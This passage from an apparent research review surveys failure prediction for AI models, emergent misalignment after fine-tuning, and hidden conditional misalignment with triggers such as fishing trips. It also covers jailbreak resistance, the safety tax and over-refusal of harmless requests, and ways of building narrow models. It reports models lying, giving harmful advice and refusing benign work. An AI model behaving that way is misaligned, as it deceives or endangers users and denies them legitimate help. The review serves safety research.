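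The variety of the questions also raises these figures, since it is easier to tell a trivial question from a nearly impossible one than to rank two of medium difficulty. In PredictaBoard, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained assessors on a single benchmark of exam-style questions. Most did little better than guessing, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7. They used only the questions' text, as did the assessors in the ADeLe study that scored above 0.8 on familiar tasks. A company whose requests are all of one kind should therefore expect weaker predictions than ADeLe's headline figure suggests.

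Researchers have begun to make similar predictions for agents. Ge, Kryvosheieva and Fried (2026), in *Agent psychometrics*, predict whether a coding agent will complete a task it has never tried, using features such as the problem statement and the state of the code. Some features come from the finished solution, so they help test designers but would not be available for a job no one has done yet. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites an AUROC of 0.841 for a predictor that uses only fixed properties of coding tasks, which is as good as some systems that watch the agent work.

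Such a predictor can help decide whether to start a task, but its estimate is the same whether a run of that task is going well or badly. For the erratic agent above, even a perfect predictor would give every task the same 80% estimate. Existing data on this point are also limited. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) uses data from 5,230 tasks and 497 agents, but its average of 1.2 attempts per agent-task pair is too low to separate difficult tasks from erratic agents.

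### A rule that rejects predicted failures

Suppose a model would answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. An assessor sorts the questions into five groups and estimates the model's chance of answering each question correctly. These estimates are correct on average within each group. The model's users reject every question whose estimate is below some minimum.

| Estimated chance of success | Questions | Right | Wrong |
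|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 400 | 392 | 8 |
| 90% | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| 75% | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 28% | 100 | 28 | 72 |

This assessor has an AUROC of 0.86, about the level ADeLe reached for the strongest models on familiar tasks. Raising the minimum makes the model more reliable, but it answers fewer questions.

| Minimum estimate | Questions accepted | Errors | Accuracy | Right answers given up |
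|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 80% | 0 |
| 50% | 900 | 128 | 86% | 28 |
| 75% | 800 | 78 | 90% | 78 |
| 90% | 600 | 28 | 95% | 228 |
| 98% | 400 | 8 | 98% | 408 |

Rejecting the worst 100 questions prevents 72 errors and gives up only 28 right answers. Raising the minimum from 90% to 98% prevents 20 more errors but gives up another 180 right answers. No minimum brings the error rate down to 1%, because the error rate is 2% even in the safest group.

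Pacchiardi and colleagues found the same steep tradeoff in real models. Their best pairs of model and assessor could accept many questions if users tolerated a 20% error rate, but far fewer at 10%. Below 5%, the accepted share fell to almost nothing for every pair. A 5% error rate may be fine for sorting email but is far too high for calculating medicine doses.

The rule also requires the estimates to be accurate, not just in the right order. In the ADeLe study, predicted and actual success rates differed by about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks. If a predicted success rate were four points too high, an expected failure rate of 5% would actually be 9%.

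A model could instead judge its own chances. *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (Moros-Daval, 2025) proposes that a model reply "I don't know" whenever its confidence is below a threshold such as 80%, with special attention to easy questions, so that users get either a correct answer or an admission of ignorance. Evidence that models can do this is mixed. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' stated confidence matched their average success more closely. On GAIA, however, stated confidence had become no better at separating successes from failures, and in some of the newest models it was worse. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that success was harder to predict from a model's internal activity before it answered when the model reasoned for longer.

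Someone still has to handle the rejected tasks. Having a person check the model's answers to them is risky, because they are mostly hard tasks, and the participants in 2024 often accepted wrong answers on hard tasks. It would be safer for the person to work out an answer before seeing the model's.

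## How training for one behaviour affects the others

A developer who knows which tasks a model fails at can try to train the fault away instead of rejecting those tasks. But a language model uses largely the same weights for every request, so changing them to improve its answers about tax can also change its answers about medicine. Shared weights also make it hard to remove one ability without affecting others. In ordinary software, by contrast, a programmer can repair the part that handles dates without touching the part that handles addresses.

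Developers usually change a specific behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a few thousand examples. If this also changes other behaviours, the results of tests the developer ran beforehand may no longer be accurate.

### Shared components

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on harmful advice, each about a different subject. All three began to give harmful answers on other subjects too. To look for shared parts, they ranked each copy's attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another, by how much each contributed to this behaviour. Three heads were among the top five in every copy. When they replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those from the original model, harmful answers became much rarer.

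| Subject of the harmful advice | Harmful answers | After replacing five heads |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% |

Replacing random heads from the same layers helped less. A few components therefore accounted for much of the fault, whatever the subject of the training, but not all of it, since the medical copy still gave more than half of its harmful answers.

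*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that fine-tuning shifted only 7–27% of a model's internal features (patterns of activity that researchers can often match to a concept). Harmful training strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened those for refusal, empathy and being an assistant. A model uses these features in conversations on almost any topic, so a small internal change can have broad effects.

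### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered the best-known example in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

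The experiment compared the model with two controls. One was trained on secure code, and the other on insecure code that the users in the examples had requested for educational purposes. Neither control showed the effect in the original tests, so training on code, even flawed code, was not enough to produce it. The effect seemed to depend on training examples in which the assistant harmed people who trusted it.

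The size of the effect depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% on eight questions and 6% on 48. Betley and colleagues had fixed the 48 in advance, but picked the eight afterwards because the answers were interesting. The lower figure is therefore fairer, but it is still not the rate to expect in everyday use, because many of the 48 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, invite bad answers.

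In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment on four models. GPT-4o graded the models' answers to the eight questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better behaviour.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93 | 94 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 96 | 68 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93 | 82 | 61 |
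| Qwen3.5-397B | 89 | 84 | 54 |

Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered every model's score. Fine-tuning on secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, so part of their decline came from fine-tuning itself. None of the models did detectably worse on a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects, so they had not simply become less able.

Training on examples other than code can also cause broad misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Wrong advice in each field caused broad misalignment, and correct advice did not. After training on wrong car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice.

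Wang and colleagues also produced the effect by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and a grader rewards some of them, in this case the wrong ones. This matters because a reward is only a number, so the model had no villainous text to imitate.

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and found the effect consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters (adjustable weights). But the copies that Haseeb and Tahir trained on bad advice, which had only about three billion parameters, gave harmful answers at least 38% of the time.

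A single overall rate also doesn't show what kind of harm a model does. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMERGE, a test that measures eight faults separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. It leaves out questions on the subject of the training, and it compares nearly every harmful dataset with a harmless one that uses the same prompts. Across eight models and 13 datasets, models with almost the same overall rate often had different faults. Wang and colleagues had already found that their models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about control or violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations.

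### Explanations

Wang and colleagues think that fine-tuning changes which character the model plays. A model learns to imitate many characters from the text in its original training. If the fine-tuning examples are bad advice, a malicious or sarcastic character is more likely to give it than a helpful assistant, so training strengthens that character. That character also has other bad habits, which then appear in other conversations.

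To test this, they searched 2.1 million features inside GPT-4o for those that became more active after harmful training. The most influential one responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the misbehaviour, because they changed it directly instead of only observing its activity.

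Costa and Vicente argue that a model's ability to represent different characters also deteriorates. They had each model answer a moral questionnaire in the role of 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the highest or lowest rating 19% of the time before fine-tuning and 73% of the time after fine-tuning on insecure code, which suggests cruder characters. But the figure also rose to 48% after fine-tuning on secure code, so ordinary fine-tuning accounts for a good part of the change.

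Schreiber and Goldstein blame overtraining for the misalignment. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure coding skill after 8 of 40 training steps and showed no significant misalignment. The misalignment appeared later, when little of the skill was left to learn.

These explanations can all be partly right, since the first two describe what changes inside a model and the third describes when it changes. Domingues and colleagues point out that the competing accounts rest on different models, data and training methods, so nobody can yet test them against each other. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning predicts how well it behaves on that question afterwards. This fits the idea that harmful training strengthens something already in the model.

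### Remedies that can hide the fault

Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to reduce GPT-4o's misalignment to 0.1%. Correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment, but found that both the misalignment and the recovery depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for answer length.

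Another remedy is to stop the training early. In the runs where misalignment appeared, Schreiber and Goldstein could stop before it did and keep an average of 93% of the new skill. Researchers can also steer a model by adjusting its internal activity while it answers. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial advice, and that steering it towards honesty lowered this to between 21% and 24%.

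In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every harmful training example and removed it after training. The models still wrote insecure code but were much less likely to misbehave elsewhere. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so learning it requires less change to the model in general. They showed the same effect with a harmless example, in which a model trained on answers in capitalised Spanish, with an instruction to speak Spanish, later replied in English but often still used capitals.

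Dubiński and colleagues found that some of these remedies hide the misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when they asked for answers in a format that resembled code. Misalignment also persisted when training on insecure code was followed by 10,000 harmless examples. With inoculation, an innocent instruction could bring the misalignment back if it resembled the one used in training, even if it had the opposite meaning.

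In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A tester who did not know about the recipes would not think to check fishing trips. A developer who has certified a safe region for a model therefore cannot assume that the region is still safe after fine-tuning, even if a sample of ordinary questions shows no change.

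### Uneven safety

Good examples may not make a model safer at everything, even if a few thousand bad examples can make it worse at everything. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on 121 models. Results were most uneven for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's safeguards. The attacks included role-play, requests in cipher, and prompts that a second AI model kept rewriting until they worked.

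On each test, Deniz and colleagues measured the gap between each model's best and worst category scores. The gap averaged 47 points for jailbreaks and 16.8 points for safety alignment, which covers plain harmful requests. A model with a 47-point gap might resist 95% of one kind of jailbreak but only 48% of another.

The difference between the best and worst scores tends to grow with the number of categories, so the standard deviation is a fairer comparison. It was still much larger for jailbreaks (17.8 points) than for safety alignment (5.6). The 47-point figure may be a little high, because the published 95% confidence interval runs from 38.9 to 47.1.

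Deniz and colleagues conclude that safety training works like overfitting, in which a model learns the examples it has seen but not the principle behind them. That is plausible, but some attacks may also be harder to resist than others. Separating the two explanations would require testing the same models before and after safety training.

The table compares six of the models. Scores are out of 100, and higher is better. The column for harmless requests measures how well a model avoids refusing them.

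| Model | Jailbreaks | Safety alignment | Harmless requests | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.4 | 97.5 | 94.4 | 91.1 |
| GPT-5 | 90.2 | 95.6 | 87.9 | 69.4 |
| Claude 3.5 | 70.5 | 99.3 | 67.2 | 80.8 |
| Claude 4.5 | 98.5 | 97.0 | 82.3 | 78.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 70.3 | 93.2 | 94.4 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.5 | 85.6 | 79.6 | 48.4 |

Of the models in the table, Qwen3.5-27B resisted jailbreaks best but had the worst privacy score. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, resistance to jailbreaks rose by 39 points while the privacy score fell by 22. The two models differ in many ways, so safety training may not have caused the fall. But anyone who expected GPT-5's privacy to have improved because its other scores had would have been wrong.

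Training for an ability can also damage safety. Developers often teach a small model to reason by training it on a stronger model's written reasoning. Deniz and colleagues found that one method of doing this reduced a model's score for resisting misleading changes of wording from 56.9 to 2.6. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that reasoning models are often at least as vulnerable as other models in safety, robustness and privacy.

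### The safety tax

The safety tax is the usefulness or ability that a model loses when developers make it safer. Deniz and colleagues measured one form of it, the refusal of harmless requests. Claude 3.5 had the highest safety alignment score of any model tested but refused about one harmless request in three. Across all the models, handling harmless requests well correlated negatively with both resisting jailbreaks (−0.39) and safety alignment (−0.22).

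These correlations are fairly weak. Squaring −0.39 gives 0.15, so resistance to jailbreaks accounts for only about 15% of the variation in how models treat harmless requests. The trade-off also varies between developers. Claude 4.5 was 28 points better than Claude 3.5 at resisting jailbreaks and 15 points better on harmless requests, although its safety alignment score fell by 2.3 points. GPT-5 also resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, but did worse on harmless requests.

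A developer can avoid some of the loss of ability from safety training by leaving the main model unchanged and putting a separate filter in front of it. In *GLiNER Guard*, Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) fine-tuned a small general text classifier to recognise harmful content. Its average score on moderation tests rose from 66.6 to 76.9, while its raw score for finding people's names in text fell from 85.2 to 83.1. The language model behind the filter lost none of its abilities, but users still suffer if the filter blocks harmless requests.

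### StateWise and weight blending

Tighter control can also reduce a model's breadth. Suppose a user asks for a summary in bullet points, then sets a limit of 100 words, and later says to drop the bullets. The model should keep to the limit and stop using bullets, but many models go on obeying withdrawn instructions. In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) call this relapse and try to train it out of Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model.

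Varshney and Yadav first taught a model to keep a list of the instructions in force and to follow them. It learned to write the correct list for 92% of turns in familiar kinds of conversation, but it relapsed almost twice as often as before. They then trained it to prefer the correct answer in 931 pairs of answers, most of which contrasted a relapse with a correct answer. This made relapses less frequent than they had been originally.

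The cost appeared on IFEval, a test with a wider range of instructions, where the model's score fell by 6.5 points. To recover some of this loss, Varshney and Yadav blended the weights of the trained model with those of the original:

blended weight = original weight + α × (trained weight − original weight)

If training had moved a weight from 0.20 to 0.30, an α of 0.5 would set it to 0.25. Blending requires no further training. The last two columns of the table come from conversations that included kinds of instruction absent from the model's training.

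| Version of the model | IFEval | Relapse | Conversations without a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.5% | 13.0% | 29.0% |
| After learning to keep the list | 66.7% | 24.6% | 32.7% |
| Fully trained | 66.0% | 9.4% | 37.0% |
| Blend, α = 0.75 | 68.6% | 12.5% | 39.7% |
| Blend, α = 0.5 | 70.6% | 15.2% | 41.3% |

The half-and-half blend scored only 1.9 points below the original on IFEval, but it lost the improvement in relapse. Varshney and Yadav describe the options as a Pareto frontier, where improving one thing always makes another worse.

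That description fits relapse and IFEval, but not every measure. The half-and-half blend completed more conversations without a mistake than any other version, because it was better at following the instructions that still applied. A user who cares about whole conversations would choose the blend and lose little breadth.

Training the model to keep the list accounted for 5.8 of the 6.5 points lost on IFEval, and it made relapse worse. The preference training that stopped relapse lowered the score by only another 0.7 points. Preference training alone may give most of the benefit while avoiding most of the loss on IFEval, but Varshney and Yadav did not try it on the original model. They suggest mixing general instructions into the training data but have not tested this.

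### Specialised agents and larger models

Some specialised systems are both more capable and safer in their own field than general ones. *OS-SPEAR* (Wu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 agents that operate phones and computers by clicking and typing. It ranked them on safety, performance, efficiency and robustness, and the top eight overall were all specialised. The safety tests included distracting pop-ups, sudden network failures and content an attacker planted to mislead the agent. UI-Venus-1.5-8B, a specialised agent, took the right action 80% of the time and the unsafe one 7% of the time. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model of the same size, took the right action 67% of the time and the unsafe one 13% of the time.

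Wu and colleagues' results show that specialising can improve control within a field. They did not test the agents on other work, so the results do not show whether specialising has drawbacks outside that field. They also excluded models like GPT-5, so the results do not show whether specialised agents beat the best general ones. Specialising did not always make an agent safe, as AgentCPM-GUI-8B ranked first for performance but fifteenth for safety.

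Greater capability sometimes improves control as well. The six largest models in the comparison all ranked in the top ten for safety, and larger models generally broke fewer rules in Rabanser and colleagues' tests. Varshney and Yadav cite earlier work in which an 8B model's relapse rate rose from 1% to 40% as instructions accumulated, and they note that stronger models may hardly relapse. If so, the 6.5-point loss came from fixing a weakness that a stronger model would not have had.

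Deniz and colleagues conclude that beyond about 4 billion parameters, the way developers train a model matters more than its size. In the Qwen3.5 family, the overall aiXamine score rose from 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 at 4 billion, but only by about three more points up to 27 billion.

### Real and avoidable trade-offs

A trade-off is real when the same input calls for two different responses. Suppose 990 carers and 10 people who want to poison someone ask a model an identically worded question about overdoses. Since the model cannot tell them apart, refusing half the requests would turn away, on average, five of the poisoners and 495 of the carers. A larger model or better training cannot change that ratio, but information about who is asking could.

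When two behaviours apply to different inputs, a trade-off between them is more likely to come from the model or the training method. Dropping bullet points when a user asks does not conflict with following other kinds of instruction, and people can do both. The loss in StateWise is therefore probably avoidable, though perhaps not in a model that small. The refusal of harmless requests is only partly avoidable. Some harmless requests look exactly like harmful ones, but others only share a word with them, and a model that understands the difference can answer those safely.

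Repeating the training with a larger model, more varied data or fewer steps can show whether the harm to other behaviours is avoidable. If the harm shrinks, it was not a fixed consequence of controlling the target behaviour. Emergent misalignment from insecure code was mostly avoidable, because stopping training early prevented it with little loss of the new skill. A larger model would not have helped, since Schreiber and Goldstein found that the effect was stronger in larger models.

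## Building capable systems of limited scope

Developers usually make a specialised language model by fine-tuning a general one. Fine-tuning can disturb the model's other behaviours but leaves most of its other abilities in place, so a coding assistant made this way can still discuss Roman history or suggest a diagnosis. A system that had never learned medicine would have no medical knowledge to misuse. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) studies two obstacles to building such systems. Some narrow skills may be hard to learn without broader training, and a general network's skills are hard to separate once learned.

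### When a narrow skill needs broader training

The first obstacle appeared in an artificial task based on parity. The parity of a string of 0s and 1s is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Each input begins with control bits, which tell the network which groups of the remaining bits to count. For example, the remaining bits might form three groups, 101, 110 and 100.

| Control bits | Groups to count | Number of 1s | Answer |
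|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | First | 2 | 0 |
| 010 | Second | 2 | 0 |
| 001 | Third | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | All three | 5 | 1 |

The last row shows a composite task. A network that can already do the three simple tasks can solve it by taking the parity of their answers, 0, 0 and 1. The network has to learn from examples which bits belong to which group.

The main experiment used four groups of four bits, hidden among 64. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four simple tasks and the composite one, and 27 of them learned the composite task, typically within 200 million examples. They trained another 40 on the composite task alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples.

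The reason is that a network learning parity gets no sign that it is close to a solution. When it has found 15 of the 16 relevant bits, it still does no better than a coin toss, because the missing bit reverses the answer half the time. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. When the mixture includes the simple tasks, a network can find each group of four separately and then combine them.

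Michaud and colleagues suggest that the network's first layer computes the simple parities and its second layer combines them. Networks with two hidden layers learned faster than networks with one, which fits this account. But 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer also learned the composite task, so the account is incomplete.

They call the task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show such strong effects. Driving systems, for example, do not need to train on a broad collection of text. Most real skills are also useful when only partly learned, since a driver who can brake but not merge is better than one who can do neither. The extra breadth that helped in the experiment was also modest, because every simple task was part of the composite one. A system may need to learn arithmetic before algebra, but the experiment gives no reason to train it on unrelated subjects.

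Very narrow language models also exist. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents Mini-Enedina, a model with 37.5 million parameters that analyses how beams bend and is incompetent at everything else by design. It predicted text in its own field almost perfectly, and all its outputs had a valid structure. These results do not show whether it analyses beams better than a large general model would.

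### Cutting down a general model

A developer who already has a general model could try to delete everything except the skill they want. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of parity tasks, then deleted the neurons that mattered least to the first family. They deleted as many as they could while still being able to restore the first skill with a little retraining. Often they could then restore some of the second skill too. How much the skills overlapped varied widely between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and in some networks the two skills separated cleanly.

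Extra training with a penalty on the weights solved the problem in these small networks. The penalty is

R = Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θᵢ²)

where g is a neuron and the θᵢ are its weights. It pushes whole neurons towards zero instead of shrinking every weight slightly. After this training, Michaud and colleagues could delete more neurons without losing the first skill, and the second skill did not come back at any level of pruning.

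They then compared three ways of making a small language model that predicts Python code. The first was to prune Llama-3.2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model from Meta, and retrain it on Python. The second was to train new models from scratch. The third was distillation, in which a new "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher", here the larger Llama-3.1-8B. For a given final size and quality, pruning needed much less data than either alternative. After losing half its neurons and a fifth of its internal dimensions, the pruned model matched the original's error on Python within 5,365 training steps.

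A model with randomly chosen components removed did almost exactly as well at that point, with an error of 1.301. This suggests that the model has no distinct set of "Python neurons", or at least none that the pruning method could identify.

Pruning also worked best on a simpler problem, recognizing handwritten even digits. It was the only method that could reliably reach 97% accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

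These comparisons favour pruning partly because they do not count the data used to train the general model. They show how to make a small specialist efficiently from a general model, which still has to be trained first. Michaud and colleagues also did not test the pruned models outside their narrow tasks, so the smaller Python model may not be much narrower in ability than the original.

Deleting one skill seems easier than deleting all but one. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, divided each neuron's importance for code by its importance for general text and removed the neurons with the highest ratios. In OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, reducing accuracy on code by 35% reduced accuracy on general text by about 5%, while reducing it by 80% reduced general accuracy by about 20%. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports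 that switching off just five attention heads sharply reduced a model's performance at one skill, such as mathematics or rhyming, with relatively little effect on its general performance. These results are compatible with skills relying on widely shared components, because removing one necessary component can disable a skill even if that component could not produce the skill alone.

### Filtering the training data

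The most direct way to keep a model ignorant of a single dangerous field is to leave that field out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) after filtering out text related to biological weapons. Their strong filter discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen". It removed 8.4% of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.4% from the final phase. In a weaker version, a second program assessed the content of the suspect documents in the final phase and discarded about half of them. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

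The models did no better than chance on questions about the filtered topics when they had to assess each possible answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. They had to choose their questions carefully, because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-choice test.

Simple filters also discard a lot of harmless text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report that the biology filter caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, reduced this waste by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous field. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model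 trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent was a model trained with a 30th. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams. It did slightly worse than an unfiltered model in biology, but no worse in other subjects.

The filtered knowledge was hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, and the models resisted relearning it far better than models with safeguards added after training. Further training on unrelated text did not restore any of the knowledge. But 300 million tokens is about 0.05% of the models' original training data, and an attacker who can run 10,000 steps can probably run more. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text may be scarcer than compute, since their biology dataset came from a project that cost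 over $200,000.

Filtering also failed against the simpler approach of giving the models a passage that contained the answer. The models could use the passage, so a search tool can supply much of what the filter removed.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, found a limit to narrowing a model's abilities by restricting its training data. They trained chess models only on games in which nobody was ever in check. At the first check in a new game, these models' top-ranked legal reply matched the move actually played 65–68% of the time, compared with 68–71% for models trained on ordinary games. The models trained without checks had learned most of what makes a good reply from other positions.

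Marosi and Antal ran a larger test with a seven-billion-parameter model and the programming language Rust. Filtering out 97% of the Rust documents lowered the model's accuracy on Rust terms from 76% to 52%. When they returned the documents, the model closed half of this gap with 2.1% of the tokens that an unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. The share of its Rust programs that compiled rose from 18% to 37%, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model.

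Marosi and Antal also found that relearning took less training as models improved at everything else. This helps to explain an apparent conflict in Rathi and Radford's results. Filtering left larger models further behind in medicine, yet they needed proportionally less training to catch up. Filtering therefore delays an ability, and a better general model can learn it with less data.

### Unlearning and distillation

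Unlearning starts with a trained model and two sets of examples, one to forget and one to retain. A common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activity towards a random direction when it processes the first set and keeps its activity unchanged on the second. This takes far less computation than training a new model, but the effect is often temporary. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model that had scored 83.2% on a test of biology related to weapons. Its score fell to 44.1%, then rose to 78.3% after ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens.

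Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model's weights can still hold knowledge after unlearning, even when its outputs don't reveal it. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically, even on Korean text. When they taught both models Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster because its weights still held knowledge from its earlier training. A new model with random starting weights, trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English model did.

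This suggested a remedy, which is to unlearn first and then distil the result into a new model. The student picks up the abilities the teacher still displays but not the ones it hides. Since training a student from nothing is expensive, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

damaged weight = (1 − α) × unlearned weight + α × β × random noise

The damaged model learns to imitate the undamaged one. A larger α destroys more of the old weights, so the hidden ability is harder to recover but the repair takes longer. In the strongest tests, this method resisted relearning as well as perfect filtering did, while using 60–80% of the computing power. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

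Performance fell more in an existing model, Gemma-2-2B. Removing knowledge related to weapons lowered its score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, by an average of 4.88%. Lee and colleagues attribute this drop to a short repair, which used text equal to only 0.015% of the model's original training data.

### Parts that a developer can remove

Another approach is to collect the dangerous knowledge in one part of the network and then delete that part. Shilov and colleagues reserved some neurons and attention heads for biology while training a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia. Text that a classifier labelled as biology could change only the reserved parts, and they trained the model on other subjects with those parts switched off. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. Learning the other subjects took about 6% more computing power than usual.

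In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a separate module for each of four fields, including virology and cybersecurity. A company could then switch on virology for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for the public. One training run replaced five separate models, each trained on filtered data. The method also removed knowledge more thoroughly than filtering when half the training data had no labels. The model's knowledge of the removed fields then matched that of an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. That is still a lot of knowledge, although removal became more thorough as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible where a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

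Both methods require a developer to train a model from scratch. Jin and colleagues instead add removable parts to a finished model. Their method, REX, works on models whose layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. REX adds new experts, then trains only those on dangerous text and only the original ones on general text. Deleting the new experts lowered Qwen3.5's score on the biology test by 48.4 points and changed its MMLU score by less than three points.

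The version of Qwen3.5 without the new experts scored 32.4% on the biology test, and 42.8% after the same fine-tuning that raised the RMU version to 78.3%. But in the REX procedure, the developer reattaches the dangerous experts during this training so they can absorb whatever dangerous knowledge it brings back, then deletes them again. An outsider who downloads the public model would train it without them. The result is therefore better evidence that the method withstands a developer's own updates than that it withstands attacks.

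The table compares how much text it took to restore a missing ability with how much an unlearned model needed in the same study.

| Study | Missing ability | How the model came to lack it | Text needed, relative to unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | Filtering documents | 1.5 times |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | Removing tokens | 13 times |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | Filtering biology articles | 6.5 times |
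| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | Also filtering related subjects | 7 times |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | Deleting reserved parts | 7 times |
| Marosi and Antal | Replies to check in chess | No training on them | 5–20 times |

Unlearning was the easiest method to reverse in every case, by margins that ranged from slight to large. None of the methods made an ability impossible to relearn.

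### Removing a hazard or reducing generality

Removing a model's knowledge of one dangerous field leaves it almost as general as before. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss across the 53 MMLU subjects outside biology and genetics. On the ten-domain AGI score, knowledge of dangerous viruses is a small part of a single domain, so removing it would hardly change the total. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes models designed for this kind of removal. They keep what they learn from each source separate so that a developer can delete it later, and they averaged 56.0% on four general tests, against 55.5% for a standard model.

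To remove hazards from a model, a developer lists what it must not know, and anything missing from the list stays in. A developer who filters out virology but forgets about nerve agents may end up with a model that knows about nerve agents. To make a system narrow, the developer instead lists what it should know, which excludes everything else without anyone having to think of it. A model trained only on beams knows about neither viruses nor nerve agents. This difference matters because nobody can list all the hazards of a general model.

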